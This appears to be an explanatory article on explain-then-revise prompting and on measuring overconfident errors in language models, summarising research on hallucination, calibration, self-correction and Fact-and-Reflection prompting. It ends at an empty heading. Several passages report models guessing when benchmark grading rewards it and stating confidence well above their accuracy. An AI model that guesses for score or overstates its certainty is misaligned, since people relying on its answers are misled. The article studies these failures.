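# Explain-then-revise prompting and overconfident errors in language models

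## What is an overconfident error, and how is it measured?

Explain-then-revise prompting makes a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer a question twice. The prompt instructs the model to write down relevant knowledge, answer the question, explain that answer, and then answer again with the explanation in view. The method is meant to reduce overconfident errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence. No published study appears to test those four steps in exactly that order, so the evidence for and against the method comes mostly from research on its individual steps and on similar methods.

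A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one (often by a weighted random draw), adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. In post-training, they use human ratings and graded tasks to adjust it to follow instructions and answer questions. Unless someone adds a search tool or another check, nothing in the procedure compares a finished sentence with the facts. The same steps can produce a birthday that appeared thousands of times in the training text or one that merely has the right format, and the two sentences read alike.

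*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) gives an example of an overconfident error. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. The model gave a different date each time (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), but his birthday is in autumn.

An overconfident error is a kind of hallucination, which Kalai and colleagues define as a plausible falsehood. Others use the word for any statement not grounded in the training text or the prompt, and they differ on whether high confidence is part of the meaning. In the broad sense, a hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported, at any level of confidence. A false birthday followed by "but I am only 10% sure" is therefore a hallucination but not an overconfident error.

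### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to both stages of development. For pretraining, they compare writing statements with the simpler job of sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half of them random errors. Now sort the pile by the model's own probabilities, counting a statement as valid if its probability lies above a certain threshold. If this test sorts a share *e* of the pile wrongly, then the share of errors in what the model writes is at least

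2*e* − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V|/|E| is the number of valid responses divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. Both corrections are usually small. A person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates, and the standard pretraining objective pushes δ towards zero. It follows that a model whose probabilities do not separate true from false statements of some kind will also write false ones, even if the training text contains no mistakes at all.

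Birthdays are a hard case because no pattern links a name to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. (Models also err on questions that they can answer correctly under another prompt, and this part of the theory does not cover those errors.)

The proof does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. They argue that post-trained models seldom decline to answer because of how developers grade them. They examined ten widely used benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models, and found that nine mark each response right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, even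 a guess with a slim chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

As a remedy, they propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the test's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *t* is 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it would score better by abstaining. With a 95% chance, it would average half a point by answering, which is better than abstaining.

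Kalai and colleagues show that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. They did not train otherwise identical models under different grading rules, so we can't tell from their work how much of the guessing in current models comes from grading.

### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and abstentions leave it unchanged. Artificial Analysis reported in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

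The firm also calculates a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model guessed when it could not answer correctly. Among leading models in October and November 2026, the rate ranged from 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

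The guessing rate depends on the reasoning setting as well as the model. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reports a rate of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its launch, and the headline results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) come from the high reasoning setting. At the medium setting, the model's guessing rate was only 4%.

The models with the most knowledge don't necessarily guess least, either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 79%, and a net score of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers in every 100. It therefore guessed on somewhat more than half of the 21 questions in 100 that it did not get right. This rate is limited as a measure of overconfidence because it reflects only whether a model answered, not how confident it was, so a wrong answer at 55% confidence counts the same as one at 99%.

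### Three measures of confidence

*Stated confidence* is the probability or degree of certainty that a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Any user can obtain it, but it is generated text and may not match the probabilities the model assigned to its answer.

*Token probability* is the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. Earlier research reviewed in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) found it a fairly accurate predictor of correctness, though ordinary users are unlikely to know how to access it. Post-training can also make it less reliable. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4 closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Token probability is also harder to use for free-form answers, because a model can phrase one answer in many ways and each phrasing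 receives only part of the total probability.

*Agreement across repeated samples* can be measured without access to the model's probabilities. A researcher asks the same question several times and counts how often the same answer comes back. If a model gives three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts, its answers to that question are clearly unreliable, which a single reply would not show. The method requires extra runs and cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

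### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of all answers.

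Take 100 answers, 60 of them at 90% confidence and 40 at 60%.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.12. All of it comes from the upper group, which contains 18 wrong answers at 90%, the overconfident errors.

Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 100 answers above have an AUROC of about 0.55, only slightly better than chance.

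Suppose that a new prompt lowers every confidence by 20 points. The upper group's confidence is now 70%, which matches its accuracy. The lower group's is 40%, which is 20 points too low, so it contributes 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 to the ECE. The ECE has improved from 0.12 to 0.08, and the number of wrong answers above 80% confidence has fallen from 18 to zero. But the AUROC is still 0.55. The 18 wrong answers in the upper group still have the same confidence as the 42 right ones, so a reader is no better able to tell them apart.

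### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,000 medical multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered with an explanation, and a second prompt then presented the answer and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100. The models ranked differently on accuracy and calibration. GPT-5 was the most accurate at 91.1%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate at 90.4% but was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.094. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE, 0.060, at 88.6% accuracy, and GPT-4o had the highest ECE, 0.127. Average ECE also varied by specialty, from 0.041 in the best to 0.141 in the worst, social and preventive medicine.

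ECE counts underconfidence as heavily as overconfidence. It also rises when a group of answers has 60% confidence and 50% accuracy, even though none of those answers has high confidence. Boie and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer from an ECE of 0.10 that at least one decision in ten involves a confidently wrong recommendation.

Cash and colleagues compared chatbots with people in five studies between late 2023 and March 2025. Both groups predicted American football results and Oscar winners, played a drawing game like Pictionary, and took two trivia quizzes. In the last three studies, they estimated their total score before and after the task. The averages were most striking in the drawing game, which had 20 sketches to identify.

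| | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

People's estimates moved slightly closer to the truth after playing, while both chatbots' estimates moved further from it. Bittel writes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research, that only the humans appeared able to adjust. The first trivia quiz does not support such a general claim. Claude Sonnet 3.5 predicted that it would get 14.1 of 22 questions right, got 16.2, and raised its estimate to 15.1 afterwards. It became less underconfident, while people's calibration did not improve.

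Calibration and discrimination also differed in the drawing game. Gemini overestimated its score by more than 13 sketches, yet its AUROC was 0.74, close to people's 0.79. Gemini's AUROC is uncertain, though, because it had only about 28 right answers in 600. On the first quiz, the four chatbots had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, so their confidence in a given answer was a poor predictor of whether it was right.

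Later models still differ widely in calibration. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested 14 models in August 2026 on 3,000 questions at the edge of their knowledge. The questions concerned invented people and things, events after the end of the training text, obscure true facts, and documents with the answer blanked out. In response to a separate prompt, the models rated their confidence from 0 to 100. For answers without hedging, the ECE ranged from 0.14 for Claude 5 Sonnet to 0.74 for Google's Gemma 4 31B.

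Models that held back more often were not necessarily better calibrated. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged on 86% of the questions, more than any other model, but had an ECE of 0.42 on the rest. GPT-5.4-mini held back on only 28% and had the second-lowest ECE, 0.37. These ECEs are much worse than the medical ones partly because of the study's design. Half of the questions had no right answer, so every unhedged answer to them counted as wrong. Şenol and colleagues also barred the extended reasoning that many current models do before answering.

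### What a second answer has to achieve

Whether a second prediction beats the first depends on two rates. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first prediction. The wrong-to-right rate *r* is the share of wrong first predictions that the second prediction corrects, and the right-to-wrong rate *d* is the share of right ones that it spoils. The second accuracy is then

*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

and revision pays only if (1 − *a*)*r* exceeds *a*·*d*.

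With *a* at 0.8 and *r* at 0.2, the model gets 20 of 100 first predictions wrong, and the second pass corrects 4 of them. The second pass can also turn some of the 80 right answers wrong. Losing 5% of them would cancel the 4 corrections, so accuracy improves only if *d* is below 0.05. At a *d* of 0.10, the model gains 4 answers, loses 8 and ends at 76%. The limit on *d* falls as initial accuracy rises. With *r* still at 0.2, the limit is 0.2 for a model that starts at 50% and about 0.022 for one that starts at 90%.

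This formula does not include confidence. If *d* is exactly 0.05 in the first example, the model ends with as many errors as it began with, but more of those errors will be overconfident if the second round raises its confidence.

An explain-then-revise loop can reduce overconfident errors by correcting the answer, lowering the confidence, or leading the model to abstain. In the earlier example, correcting the 18 wrong answers given at 90% confidence is the best outcome, provided the 42 right answers at that confidence stay right. Lowering confidence, whether through a prompt or through training for calibration, helps a reader only if confidence falls further on the 18 wrong answers than on the 42 right ones. Abstention also depends on separating these two groups. A rule to abstain below 70% would remove all 40 answers given at 60%, 24 of them right, and keep all 18 overconfident errors.

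## How does the extract, predict, explain, predict loop work?

The loop consists of four requests to one model. Write *x* for the question, *k* for the knowledge the model writes down, *y*₁ for its first prediction, *e* for its explanation and *y*₂ for its second prediction. The model then produces

- *k* from *x*
- *y*₁ from (*x*, *k*)
- *e* from (*x*, *k*, *y*₁)
- *y*₂ from (*x*, *k*, *y*₁, *e*)

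Every input after *x* is the model's own text, so the loop is a form of intrinsic self-correction, which means revision without outside help such as search results or feedback on *y*₁. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by rereading its own output. That would be true of a reasoner that had already drawn every conclusion from the question, but a language model often has not. It may leave a fact it learned in training out of a short answer. Once it has written the fact down, everything it writes afterwards can depend on it. If the loop improves an answer, it does so by bringing out knowledge that the model had but did not use.

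### Four prompts

A prompt for the extraction step could read:

> List the facts you know that bear on this question, one per line, and mark any you are unsure of. Do not answer the question yet.

In the extract step, the model reads only the question and writes a short list of statements. *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (2024) tried to raise accuracy with a similar request, asking the model for a short document that would help with the answer. Fact-and-Reflection prompting also has the model write down facts first. None of the later steps checks the list against a source, so a false statement can reach the final answer.

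For the first prediction, the context contains the question and the list:

> Using the notes above, answer the question in one line.

After the model answers, a follow-up message requests a confidence score. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) has a suitable wording, "How confident are you in your previous answer?", with a score from 0 to 100. Because the request comes after the answer, it cannot influence the answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that scores given after answering were usually better calibrated than scores given before, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gains were modest overall and largest in mathematics.

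The explanation prompt adds the first prediction to the context:

> Go through the notes one at a time and explain whether each supports the answer, contradicts it or leaves it open. Name any step in the reasoning that the notes do not cover. Do not give a new answer.

The explain step produces a paragraph of reasons. One argument for it is an analogy with human learning. People who explain examples to themselves learn better and judge their own understanding more accurately, according to *You Can Do Better! If You Elaborate the Reason When Making Prediction* (2021). That paper used the analogy to motivate training a network, so it isn't evidence that a prompted model will judge itself more accurately.

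There is also reason for caution, because the model writes *e* with both the input and *y*₁ already in the context. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) calls this kind of explanation "rationalizing" and uses "reasoning" for an explanation that a model writes from the input alone.

The last prompt has the whole record in view:

> Read the question, notes, answer and explanation again, then give your final answer. It may be the same as the first. If you are less than 70% confident in it, reply "I don't know".

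The loop then repeats the confidence question. This step lets the explanation affect the answer, and the threshold lets the model abstain. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) has a fuller version for long answers. Its prompt instructs the model to remove any claim whose confidence is below the threshold, or replace it with a vaguer claim that clears the threshold, and to add nothing new. For example, a model unsure of an exact year could name the decade instead.

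A confidence threshold is only as reliable as the confidence scores it uses. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested small models on questions about medical images and found no prompting strategy that consistently improved calibration. Agreement across repeated samples was better calibrated than the models' stated confidence, but required more computation.

### One question, two runs

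The following example runs are invented. The question is "In which city did Australia's federal parliament meet in 1920?", and the right answer is Melbourne.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Canberra is the capital. The government chose the site in 1908. Parliament moved there in 1927. | Canberra is the capital. The government chose the site in 1908. Building began in 1913. |
| First prediction | Canberra | Canberra |
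| Confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Explanation | Canberra is the capital, which supports the answer. But parliament moved there only in 1927, which contradicts it. | Canberra is the capital, which supports the answer. Building began seven years before 1920, so parliament had a home there by then. |
| Second prediction | Melbourne | Canberra |
| Confidence | 85% | 96% |

In Run A, the model replaces an overconfident wrong answer with the right one. In Run B, the answer stays wrong and the model's confidence rises by six points. A user who saw only the final lines would have more reason to trust the wrong answer.

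Every note in run B is true, but the explanation wrongly treats seven years of building as proof that parliament had moved in. The prompt included an instruction to identify any step that the notes did not cover, but the model filled the gap with an assumption. The two runs already differed at the extraction step, where only run A produced the date 1927. Because word choice is partly random, the same model could produce either run.

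### Explaining before or after the answer

In the first half of run A, the model answers and then gives reasons. Researchers call this order *predict-then-explain* (or predict-and-explain). The reverse order is *explain-then-predict*. Its best-known example is chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, so reasons that come after an answer cannot change it. The loop contains both orders, since *e* comes after *y*₁ and before *y*₂.

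In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) compared giving a verdict before the explanation with giving it after. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and to explain the verdict. The network that gave its verdict first was right 83.96% of the time, about the same as one that gave no explanations. In two versions of the reverse order, one network wrote an explanation and another chose a verdict from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to between 81.6% and 81.7%, but the explanations improved. In a hand-checked sample, 34.68% of explanations for right verdicts were correct when the verdict came first, compared with 49.8% and 64.27% in the two reverse-order versions.

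These figures do not isolate the effect of explaining first, because the networks also differed in other ways. Camburu and colleagues selected the verdict-first network for the accuracy of its verdicts and the others for the quality of their explanations. The version that reached 64.27% also had an attention mechanism, a component for weighing the words of the input, which the verdict-first network lacked.

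*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) applied both orders to prompted models. Explanations produced small to moderate gains on three early models and larger gains on a fourth, OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Current prompts still use both orders. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), one prompt requires step-by-step reasoning before the answer, and another requires the answer first, then a fixed number of one-sentence steps.

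Asking a model to explain its answer can raise accuracy on hard problems. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models answered 62.2% of graduate economics problems correctly when the prompt asked for an explanation and 55.2% when it did not. The models often gave explanations even when the prompt did not ask for them, so the comparison may understate the effect of explaining. It also does not establish where the explanation should go.

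### Conversation and wording

A chat model keeps no memory of its own between calls. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) describes how chat software typically joins all earlier messages into one text, labels each with its author's role and sends the whole text again. So if all four steps run in one conversation, the model reads *y*₁ as its own earlier message. In a new conversation, the user decides what to copy across and can present the answer as someone else's.

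That choice is likely to affect how often the answer changes. Tao and colleagues found that models revised answers from other models more often than their own, and that these revisions produced larger but less consistent changes. A fresh conversation may therefore raise both the wrong-to-right rate and the right-to-wrong rate. By the formula for second accuracy, raising both tends to lower accuracy for a model whose first answers are mostly right.

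The wording of a revision prompt can also make a model more likely to change its answer. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) compared several revision prompts and recommended leaving out phrases such as "find the problem" or "correct your answer", because they hint that something is wrong. With neutral wording and random sampling turned off, accuracy rose for every model in the comparison. Biased wording lowered accuracy in some cases.

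The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) mixes the two approaches. It describes the model as "strict, skeptical, and meticulous" and tells it not to assume the answer is either right or wrong. If there is no demonstrable error, the model should write "No errors found." The prompt also forbids a new answer, which keeps the explanation separate from the second prediction.

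*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that a user who simply asks a model to think again can trust the answer more if the model keeps it, and less if the model changes it. But the user has to ask after every answer, because asking only when they already know the answer is wrong steers the model towards the one they have in mind.

### Rounds, stopping and cost

The explanation and second prediction can repeat, with each new answer going back for another explanation. The standard example is Self-Refine, which Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, introduced for tasks such as writing dialogue and speeding up code. One model writes a draft *y*₀, writes feedback on it, and revises it with the feedback in view:

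- feedback*ₜ* from (*x*, *yₜ*)
- *yₜ*₊₁ from (*x*, *y*₀, feedback₀, …, *yₜ*, feedback*ₜ*)

The process stops after a set number of rounds, at most four in the experiments, or when the feedback contains a signal that the draft needs no more work. *FLEx* (2026) uses a one-round version in which the model either lists the required edits or writes "None", which ends the process.

When Madaan and colleagues tested older GPT models on code optimization, most of the gain came in the first round, which raised the score from 22.0 to 27.0. The next two rounds raised it to 27.9 and 28.8. Scores kept improving for longer when the models had to write sentences that included up to 30 given concepts, rising from 12.1 to 26.1, 39.6 and 46.1. Feedback also worked better when it named a particular fault. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of a text, the score was 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with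 generic feedback and 0 with no feedback.

Most of those tasks have many acceptable outputs, and a draft can improve gradually. A factual question usually has one right answer, which makes it more like the mathematics problems, where Self-Refine gained between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on those problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Its first answers were right 74.8% of the time, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. A stopping rule that relies on the model's approval would end the loop with those wrong answers uncorrected.

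Stopping early can keep the model from becoming more confident in a wrong answer. If run B had ended when the model explained its answer and found no fault, it would have reported its first confidence rating, 90%, instead of its second, 96%, though the answer would still have been wrong.

The basic loop takes four calls to the model, or six if the user asks the confidence questions separately. Each extra round of explaining and predicting adds two calls. Stopping after the explanation saves one call. Putting all the instructions in a single prompt takes only one call, but the user then can't inspect or edit the text between steps.

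Each call rereads the text from earlier calls, so the loop uses more compute than the number of calls suggests. Suppose a question is 50 tokens long, the notes 150, each answer 20 and the explanation 200. Leaving aside the instructions and confidence questions, the model reads 50, 200, 220 and 420 tokens in the four calls, for a total of 890, and writes 390. For a direct answer, it reads 50 and writes 20.

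### The closest relatives of the loop

*Explain and Predict, and then Predict Again* (Zhang, Rudra and Anand, 2021) describes the method with the most similar name, but it works quite differently. It uses two networks built on BERT, an early language model, for tasks such as fact-checking. The first network was trained on passages marked by people to predict the answer and mark the words that justified it. The second was trained to predict the answer from the marked words alone, with each unmarked word replaced by a full stop. Task performance rose by up to 7% over earlier methods. At test time, the system ignores the first prediction, so it does not revise an answer. The second network also cannot use the first answer, whereas a prompted model has *y*₁ in its context.

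Metacognitive Prompting is much closer to the loop. Wang and Zhao (2023), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, put five numbered instructions into a single prompt, and four of them match the loop's steps. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, a master's thesis by Candussio (2026), has a similar structure, and its labels come from philosophy.

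| Loop | Wang and Zhao | Candussio |
|---|---|---|
| Extract knowledge | Understand the text | Researcher supplies relevant passages |
| First prediction | Make a preliminary judgment | Thesis: propose an answer |
| Explanation | Critically assess the judgment, and reassess it if unsure | Antithesis: comment on whether and why the answer is correct |
| Second prediction | Confirm a final answer and explain it | Synthesis: choose the final answer |

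Wang and Zhao's fifth instruction asks the model to state its confidence, from 0 to 100%, only once, at the end. They tested four models, including GPT-4, on 600 examples from each of ten language-understanding datasets. Without worked examples, their prompt raised average scores by 4.8% to 6.4%, in relative terms, over a simple chain-of-thought prompt. They compared the final answers with those from other prompts, not with the model's own preliminary judgments, so the gain may come as much from the first instruction as from the critical assessment.

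In two of their examples, the assessment turned a correct answer into an overconfident error. Asked whether "excite" has the same meaning in a sentence about neurons and one about fireworks, a model first correctly answered no. On reassessment, it decided that both sentences involved triggering a reaction and changed its answer to yes, with 90% confidence. The same thing happened with two uses of "easiness", at 85% confidence.

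The totals are no more reassuring. Wang and Zhao counted anything above 75% as high confidence and averaged the results over all models and datasets:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55.6% | 5.1% |
| Wrong | 32.5% | 6.8% |

About 83% of the wrong answers in the table came with high confidence, which casts doubt on their conclusion that the method typically gives an accurate picture of its own performance. Without the same table for an ordinary prompt, we can't tell whether the five stages made this overconfidence better or worse. *MetaFaith* (2025) later used metacognitive prompts for the narrower purpose of making a model's wording reflect its uncertainty, and reported improvements across models and tasks without a loss of performance.

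Candussio's pipeline beat both direct answers and chain of thought on multiple-choice questions that require combining several passages. The pipeline received the relevant passages at every stage, so its results do not apply to a model that has to write *k* from memory.

There is no direct test of the full sequence, so the remaining evidence comes from tests of its parts. *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* tested the helpful document and the explanation separately as remedies for overconfidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) came close to testing the full sequence, using six current models. After each session of matching texts to authors, the researchers revealed the correct authors and asked the model to explain its reasoning. The models almost always accepted the error as their own, and blamed the texts or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek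 V4, which opened nearly every explanation by thanking the user, had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six in the blind condition. The researchers did not give the model another attempt in the same conversation to see whether its explanation changes the answer. That step matters most for the loop, and they left it for later work.

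## Does writing down relevant knowledge first reduce overconfidence?

Writing down relevant facts before answering usually makes a model more accurate. But by itself, this often makes the model more confident in the answers it still gets wrong. The clearest drop in overconfidence came from a prompt that also made the model cite sources for its facts and reason about them before answering.

### How notes improve answers

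Thinking before answering helps mainly by making stored facts easier to recall, according to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). Thinking may also let a model infer facts it never stored. For example, a model could work out that Oasis played early gigs at the Boardwalk by recalling that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a famous 1990s club there that hosted new bands.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) found two reasons why reasoning helps with factual questions. Writing extra text gives the model more computation before it answers, and recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve. But when a model hallucinated facts while reasoning, its final answer was less likely to be right.

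In *Empowering Self-Learning of LLMs*, Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested a prompt much like the extract step. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote down relevant concepts, principles and facts, then reasoned from them. It averaged 52.8% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 49.1% for direct answers and 44.1% for chain of thought. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, accuracy rose from 24.0% to 29.9%.

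In Huang and colleagues' results, the method scored highest on only three of the six benchmarks, although they write that it beat other prompts on all six. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, it scored slightly below direct answers. Huang and colleagues did not measure confidence.

One example shows how a false note can lead to a wrong answer. Asked how many three-digit positive integers there are (the correct answer is 900), the model correctly noted that they run from 100 to 999. It then added a false rule for counting them, calculated a total of 4,356, and chose 999 from the options.

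### Fact-and-Reflection

In *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured confidence as well as accuracy. In FaR's fact step, the model lists the facts needed to answer the question and names their sources. In the reflection step, it reasons from those facts before answering. The idea comes from research on anchoring in people, who tend to stick to the first fact that comes to mind. Recalling several facts before reasoning can reduce the resulting overconfidence.

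The researchers first compared six existing kinds of prompt:

- a direct question
- a "knowledge" prompt, which asks the model to generate some knowledge about the question before answering
- chain of thought
- Self-Ask, which breaks the question into follow-up questions
- self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over ten answers
- a version of "tree of thoughts", which simulates a discussion between experts

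They tested these methods and FaR on OpenAI's text-davinci-003, using 229 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA (such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?") and 100 factual questions from Web Questions.

Zhao and colleagues measured confidence by token probability, by stated confidence, and by P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is true or false. Across the existing prompts, stated confidence had the worst average ECE at 0.427, followed by P(True) at 0.413 and token probability at 0.273. They therefore left stated confidence out of their main results, which average the other two measures. This makes the main results less informative for most users of the loop, who see only stated confidence.

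They also reported MacroCE, which they define as the mean of two errors, the average confidence in wrong answers and the average shortfall from 100% confidence in right ones. Some of their values exceed 100%, so the tables must give the sum instead. Subtracting that sum from 100 gives the gap between average confidence in right answers and average confidence in wrong ones, and a wider gap means better discrimination.

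| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 60.3% | 0.303 | 45.4 |
| Knowledge first | 69.9% | 0.330 | 26.1 |
| Chain of thought | 67.2% | 0.296 | 37.7 |
| Self-Ask | 60.7% | 0.264 | 33.4 |
| Self-consistency | 63.3% | 0.347 | 32.4 |
| Simulated experts | 58.5% | 0.330 | 26.5 |
| FaR, facts and sources only | not given | 0.295 | 29.5 |
| FaR, all steps | 64.0% | 0.228 | 53.0 |

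The knowledge prompt is the closest to the loop's extract step. It produced the highest accuracy in the table, almost ten points above the direct question. But ECE rose slightly, and the confidence gap shrank from 45 points to 26, making the model's confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Full FaR had the lowest ECE and the widest gap. Zhao and colleagues report a 23.5% drop in ECE, although the fall from 0.303 to 0.228 is about 25%. With the fact step alone, ECE barely changed and the gap narrowed by 16 points. Removing the sources from full FaR raised ECE to 0.284. The wider gap came almost entirely from token probability, where it grew from 32 to 47 points, while with P(True) it stayed at about 59.

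FaR also produced more answers that included doubts, such as "there is not yet sufficient evidence to answer". These appeared in 8.8% of answers, compared with 3.9% under chain of thought. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose one answer, the share was 59.2%. Under standard FaR, accuracy was 25% for answers that included doubts and 67% for those that did not. Under chain of thought, the figures were 60.2% and 69.9%, so the doubts were much less informative.

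The 25% figure is uncertain because 8.8% of 329 questions is only about 29 answers. Some of those answers were also closer to abstentions than mistakes. For example, when asked whether an owl monkey would enjoy a strawberry, the model replied that it could not answer with current evidence, which counts as wrong under the marking scheme.

FaR reduced overconfidence, but confidence still exceeded accuracy on all three measures, with the largest gap for stated confidence. FaR also lowered ECE on three open models with 13 billion parameters, from 0.194 to 0.111 for Vicuna, 0.171 to 0.101 for Baichuan 2, and 0.193 to 0.154 for Llama 2. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

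Later evidence on reflection is mixed. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that a self-reflection prompt often increased overconfidence on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but generally improved calibration on FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. It did not test FaR, and it concluded that a model's training and size mattered more than the prompt.

### Notes compared with other prompts

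*When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* tested background notes alongside several other remedies. The researchers asked each model to answer questions and say whether it was certain of each answer. They defined overconfidence as the share of all answers in which the model was wrong but said it was certain.

The table gives the range of changes for three models (Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and a 2023 version of ChatGPT) on two sets of questions, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. Changes are in percentage points relative to an ordinary prompt.

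| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Certain but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write a short document that helps with the answer | +1.7 to +4.3 | +3.0 to +18.5 |
| Explain the answer | +2.1 to +6.1 | −3.2 to +7.9 |
| Threaten a penalty for wrong answers marked certain | −7.1 to −0.2 | −37.0 to −0.7 |
| Challenge the answer | 0 | −53.2 to −15.2 |
| Answer first, then judge certainty, step by step | −2.1 to −0.3 | −6.4 to +4.3 |
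| Threaten a penalty and ask for an explanation | −3.5 to +6.1 | −25.7 to +4.2 |

Having the model write a helpful document before answering raised both accuracy and overconfidence in all six combinations of model and question set. Overconfidence increased most for ChatGPT on HotpotQA. Its accuracy rose from 19.5% to 22.7%, but the share of answers that were certain and wrong rose from 27.5% to 45.9%. As a proportion of its wrong answers, those it was certain of rose from about a third to almost three fifths. The researchers suggest that a model trusts an answer more when it has a document to rely on, even one it wrote itself.

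Challenging the answer cut overconfidence the most, but mainly because the models then marked their answers as uncertain on 79% to 98% of questions. On Natural Questions, ChatGPT marked 96% of its right answers as uncertain. Threatening a penalty had a large effect on Llama 2 and a much smaller one on the other two models.

Asking for an explanation gave the best accuracy in most cases. Overconfidence changed little, except on HotpotQA, where ChatGPT's rose by 7.9 points. Asking for an explanation worked better on GPT-4, which the researchers tested on 500 questions from each set. On HotpotQA, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 51.6%, and its certain-but-wrong share fell from 42.2% to 25.4%. They did not try the helpful document on GPT-4, so these results don't show whether a stronger model would avoid the overconfidence that the document caused in the other models.

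### When the notes cover only part of the question

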